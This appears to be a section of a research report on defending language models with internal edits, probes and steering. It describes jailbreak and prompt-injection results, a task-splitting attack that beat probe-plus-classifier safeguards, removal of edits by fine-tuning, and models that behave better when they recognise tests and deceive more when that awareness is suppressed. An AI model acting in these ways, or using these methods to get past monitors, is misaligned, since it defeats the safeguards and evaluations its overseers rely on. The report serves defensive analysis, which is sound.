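The mechanism also suggests how to attack the network. With a single 12-hour clock, turning one number's angle by just over 15 degrees would make the next hour the closest answer. With several clocks, an attacker has to disturb more than one. Stevinson and colleagues used this to design an attack without gradients. For the sum 0 + 0, it needed a change of size 0.22, compared with 0.17 for a gradient search and 0.97 for altering a single input value. The network's features had perpendicular directions, so it was vulnerable without any superposition.

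*Attacking the Representation Manifold*, a 2026 study of modular addition, confirms that successful attacks concentrate on the frequencies the network uses. Attacks limited to those frequencies did about as well as an unrestricted white-box search. The overlap between two networks' frequencies also predicted whether an attack on one would work on the other.

The same knowledge helps explain adversarial training as a defense. The study predicted that this training would make a network more robust by spreading its computation over more frequencies, so that an attacker would have to disturb more of them. The extra frequencies use up some of the network's capacity. Training models to refuse through several directions follows a similar logic. Stevinson and colleagues instead tried training aimed at provable resistance to small changes. For changes up to a set size, it raised accuracy under attack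 from 0 to 85 percent, but larger changes still broke the network in the same way.

Stevinson and colleagues' attacks fed the network inputs that don't correspond to any whole number, much as an embedding-space attack feeds a language model vectors that match no text. A user who could only type whole numbers couldn't carry them out. But the results are evidence against the idea that a complete explanation makes a model safe. Understanding a mechanism helps attackers disrupt it as well as defenders protect it, and the mechanism may be fragile even if it is well understood.

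### The case for editing a bottleneck

These explanations don't imply that every edit must fail. The edits that attackers have broken mostly changed a broad direction, a range of layers or a handful of features, and nobody had shown that the behavior had to pass through them. In the two-route model, the place where the model adds the routes together is a true bottleneck. A researcher could cap the total there at 0.9 without editing either route, and raising b would then achieve nothing. This would work even against a strong attacker, and the defender wouldn't need to know how many routes there are.

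An edit at the source of some information could last for a similar reason. If a model looks up a fact in only one place and an edit deletes it there, later layers never receive the fact and can't pass it on. Retraining did recover less after edits to where the model looks up athletes' sports than after edits to where it extracts the answer.

Other evidence supports this view. Removing one direction made many chat models stop refusing, so a complicated behavior can depend heavily on a narrow part of the model. Self-repair is usually incomplete, and in the one task tested at several model sizes, it was weaker in larger models. Stevinson and colleagues' toy classifiers show that a whole class of adversarial examples can disappear when a network's features stop sharing directions. Someone who holds this view can reasonably attribute past failures to poor choices of where to edit.

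The main difficulty is that harmful abilities are probably harder to confine than refusal. A model that no longer refuses can still use its general ability to answer. But to stop a model from writing malicious code, an edit has to block an ability that shares most of its mechanisms with ordinary programming. The routes to harmful behavior may meet only at places that harmless behavior also needs, such as the final step that turns activations into words. An edit there would be hard to get around, but it could ruin the model.

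The residual stream adds another problem, because information already in it can continue past any layer. A single attention head or MLP layer in the middle of the model can therefore be a bottleneck for a behavior only if training leaves that behavior no other path.

### What would prove a bottleneck

A proof of robustness would need to show that the behavior can't occur without the edited part, for any input the threat model allows. When directional ablation is built into the weights, no input can restore the direction r, but we would still need to prove that the behavior requires r.

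Researchers can sometimes calculate such a guarantee for a small network and a small change to an image. Doing so for text is much harder. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, too many to check one by one. A bound that covered every possible input vector would also cover every prompt, but it might be too loose to be useful, because it would also have to cover vectors that no text produces.

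Without a proof, researchers can still try to refute the claim by collecting many different attacks that work on the unedited model and holding the proposed bottleneck at its harmless value while each one runs. If any attack still succeeds, the behavior has another route. Coalson and Hong ran a similar test in reverse. They restored the refusal direction during a jailbreak and the attack stopped working, but they tested only one jailbreak on one model.

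A stronger test would search the edited model for backups with Gong and colleagues' method, then use gradients and attack agents to amplify any remaining routes to the behavior. The researchers should also confirm that the same attacks work once they undo the edit, and add a relearning test if the threat model includes retraining. If the edited model survives all of this, that would be good evidence that the edited part is a bottleneck for attackers with the same access and effort. One successful attack that leaves the edited part untouched would disprove this.

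## Where can a developer rely on an internal edit, and what can be claimed for it?

Nobody has proved that a language model's harmful behavior has to pass through the part an edit changes, so a developer should assume that a persistent attacker will eventually get around the edit. The edit may still be worth making if the attacker risks something during the search. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, gets the attacker banned with probability d, and otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. Then

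chance of succeeding before a ban = p ÷ (p + d)

If p and d are both 4 percent, the attacker succeeds half the time. An edit that cuts p to 1 percent lowers this to 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 percent. Without monitoring, d is zero and the attacker always succeeds eventually, with or without the edit. Bans also have to be hard to evade. An attacker with ten accounts would succeed against the edited model at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent.

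### Three deployments

| | Hosted chat model | Agent that reads untrusted content | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can change | Their own messages | Web pages, emails and files the agent reads | The weights, the activations and all the code around the model |
| What the developer can watch | Messages, replies and activations | The same, plus every use of a tool | Nothing after the download |
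| What the developer can limit | Accounts, topics and number of attempts | Which actions the agent may take | Only what goes into the release |
| Whether the developer can update it | Yes | Yes | Only in later releases |
| What a failure costs | A harmful answer, which the developer may notice | An action against the user, which may be irreversible | Lasting loss of the protection in every altered copy |

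An edit has the most support in a hosted chat model, where the developer can also decide who gets which version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos.

These controls work only while only the developer has the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 warns that a sophisticated, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model's biology capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. The thief would then have the same access as someone who downloads an open-weight model, and could run it without these controls.

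When the target is an agent, the attacker often has no account to ban and can plant the same text in many places. VentureBeat reports that test results for Claude Opus 4.6 varied enormously with the setting. In a restricted coding environment, prompt injection never worked in 200 attempts. When the agent operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. Eight independent attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6 percent, so some situations must be much harder to attack than others. An average success rate would hide the situations where the agent is nearly defenseless.

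Only edits to the weights matter for a downloadable model, and a short fine-tuning run undoes even the best of them. A developer deciding whether to release such a model should therefore assume that someone will remove the edit.

### Steering and persona vectors as diagnostic tools

AI companies use methods that act on a model's internals both to study their models and to stop attackers, and the two uses need different evidence. Anthropic steers its models while assessing their alignment, or how well their behavior matches what the company intends. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.6 can often tell tests from real use, even when it doesn't mention the difference.

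Researchers find directions that represent being tested, suppress them and rerun the test to see what a model does when it doesn't suspect one. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.7, deception rose more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic also steered Mythos 5 against its internal awareness of a grader, which changed how the model communicated in coding tasks.

In these tests, the steering only has to work on prompts the researchers chose, and no user is searching for an input that brings the direction back. The main danger is that steering disturbs the model generally, so that the bad behavior reflects damage rather than what the model would do unobserved. Steering by the same amount along random directions helps check for this. A good result makes the test more informative, but it isn't evidence that the same vector could stop an attacker.

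Persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy, can also be used in training. In 2025, researchers including some at Anthropic added the vector for an unwanted trait to a model's activations while fine-tuning it on data that encouraged that trait, and removed the vector afterwards. Because the vector already supplied the trait, fine-tuning did less to build it into the weights. They tested this on small open-weight models and against flawed training data, which doesn't adapt to the defense as an attacker would.

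*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) argues that persona vectors are more useful for showing what training has done to a model than for controlling the model's behavior. It is not yet known whether they remain accurate after further fine-tuning.

### Activation probes as a security barrier

The internal barriers that Anthropic and Google have deployed mainly read activations without changing them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations from every conversation as the model writes. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model also examines the conversation, and the system combines their scores:

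final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

With weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −1 give 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65, so a strong signal from the probe can outweigh mild disagreement from the classifier. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. In one example, it needs about 1/20,000 as much computation per token as a small separate classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal.

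Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to find a single method that would get this system to answer eight dangerous questions in detail. One attack got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, but none got answers to all eight.

That is a far larger test than most internal edits have faced, but its size makes it look like stronger evidence than it is. An earlier version without the probe had five such serious failures in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce one failure or none about half the time, so the test can't show that the new system is more robust. The red-teamers also found no method that got the earlier version to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty program later found one, with considerable effort and automated tools, and the same could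 happen to the newer system.

Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and designed new versions that did better. Using a probe and passing only the uncertain cases to a language model produced fewer errors than using the language model alone, at about 1/50 of the cost. The probes are very good value for catching ordinary misuse, but Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

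Anthropic also briefly planned to use steering as a barrier. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced safeguards that would make the model less useful for building frontier AI models, without showing users when they were active. The announcement, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, listed steering vectors among the possible methods. After heavy criticism, Anthropic replaced these safeguards within 48 hours with a visible switch to a weaker model. The episode shows how fast a developer can change the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it provides no evidence about how well the steering would have resisted attack.

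### Why layers don't simply multiply

An edit usually works alongside other defenses. Input and output classifiers screen requests and replies, and permission checks decide whether an agent may take an action. If one layer misses 10 percent of attacks and another also misses 10 percent, it is tempting to conclude that only 1 percent get through both. The correct calculation is

share that gets through = share the first layer misses × share of those the second also misses

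If the first layer misses 10 percent of attacks and the second misses 60 percent of those, 6 percent get through. If both miss the same attacks, the second layer adds nothing. An adaptive attacker makes matters worse by searching for inputs that both layers miss.

Layers that depend on the same internal signal are especially likely to fail together. For example, a long conversation that makes a harmful request look harmless inside the model could defeat both a probe and steering that switches on only when the activations look harmful. A separate classifier has its own activations, so its mistakes may be different. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two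 classifiers. However, nobody had designed these attacks to defeat the combination.

The way layers are connected also affects how many attacks get through. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system, the classifier checks only what the probe passes on, which saves a great deal of computation but means that any attack the probe misses gets through. Suppose the probe misses 20 of 1,000 attacks, and the combined score misses 5 percent of the other 980. Then 20 + 49 = 69 attacks get through, and no improvement to the classifier can stop the 20 that the probe missed.

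Permission checks don't depend on the model recognizing an attack. A rule against emailing anyone the user hasn't named still works after an injection has fooled the model. But the checks have to cover the attacks that the edit misses. CounterSteer stops most tool hijacks but lets through more of the attacks that change a detail of a legitimate action. A check that only covers whether the agent may send email would miss the same attacks. Comparing the recipient with the user's original request, or asking the user to confirm, would catch many of them.

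Some weaknesses affect nearly every layer of defense. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes outside tests of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, which also combine a probe with a classifier. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, but never got a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, the testers split a forbidden task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as explaining a type of flaw or writing a small utility. In four of those sessions, they got a working attack after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. An edit that suppresses harmful replies would probably have missed these requests too, because each one looked legitimate on its own. To catch this, a developer would have to connect requests across conversations.

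Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without help, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little. Two other outside tests found even less. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for 2 of 200 harmful or borderline questions.

A developer should also test each layer with the others switched off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious agent tasks less often than any other model in the comparison. With the safeguards on, Anthropic has found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category. Testing the complete system alone would not have shown how much it relies on those safeguards.

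### Cheap repairs or false confidence?

Supporters of internal edits can accept that attackers will break them and still argue that they are useful. Many edits are quick to make. Training circuit breakers into a small model, for example, takes about 20 minutes. An edit can also target one behavior without full retraining, and a developer can switch off a run-time edit if it causes trouble. Making attacks harder is useful when every additional attempt risks a ban. The alternatives also have drawbacks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. A more precise tool might catch fewer of those.

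The objection is that an edit's precision makes it look better understood than it is. The label on a "deception" vector comes from the examples used to find it, so the vector may not explain deception even if it lowers a deception score. A failed search for a direction can also mislead. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, the standard method could not extract one persona vector from a model, but transferring the vector from a related fine-tuned model recovered it. A developer using only the standard method might have concluded that there was nothing to edit. Confidence in an edit can do harm if it leads the developer to drop a classifier or give an agent wider permissions.

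The objection applies more to what developers claim about edits than to their use. An edit that lowers an attacker's success rate while barely affecting ordinary users is worth adding to a hosted model. It doesn't justify removing another defense until someone has attacked the system without that defense.

### Wording a claim

A useful claim names the model, the attacker, the attacker's budget, the result and the side effects. For CounterSteer, it could read:

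On gpt-oss-20b, CounterSteer reduced the success rate of prompt injection from 67.3 to 17.5 percent. The attacker was an automated program that controlled only the text returned by tools and revised it over six rounds. The agent kept 90.6 percent of its ordinary performance. We have not tested an attacker who uses the steering vector to rewrite the whole command.

The evidence can't support this version:

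> CounterSteer removes the direction that makes agents obey injected commands, so agents that use it are safe from prompt injection.

Leaving out any part of the first claim would mislead readers. Without the model's name, they might expect the same protection on Llama-3.1-8B, where CounterSteer helped much less. Reporting only fixed attacks would make the defense look stronger than it is, and omitting the side effects would hide its downsides for ordinary users. The developer should also give the date and name the model that wrote the attacks.

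Anthropic describes jailbreaking Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible". Outsiders can't check that statement because it doesn't specify how much effort an attacker puts in. The Trajectory Labs result includes the hours, the number of requests and the outcome, so another team could spend twice as long and see whether the outcome changes.

For downloadable weights, a developer could accurately say that INSEP makes refusal much harder to edit out of Llama-3.2-1B. The developer should disclose in the same statement that a short fine-tuning run removed nearly all of the protection, because anyone deciding whether to release the weights needs both results.
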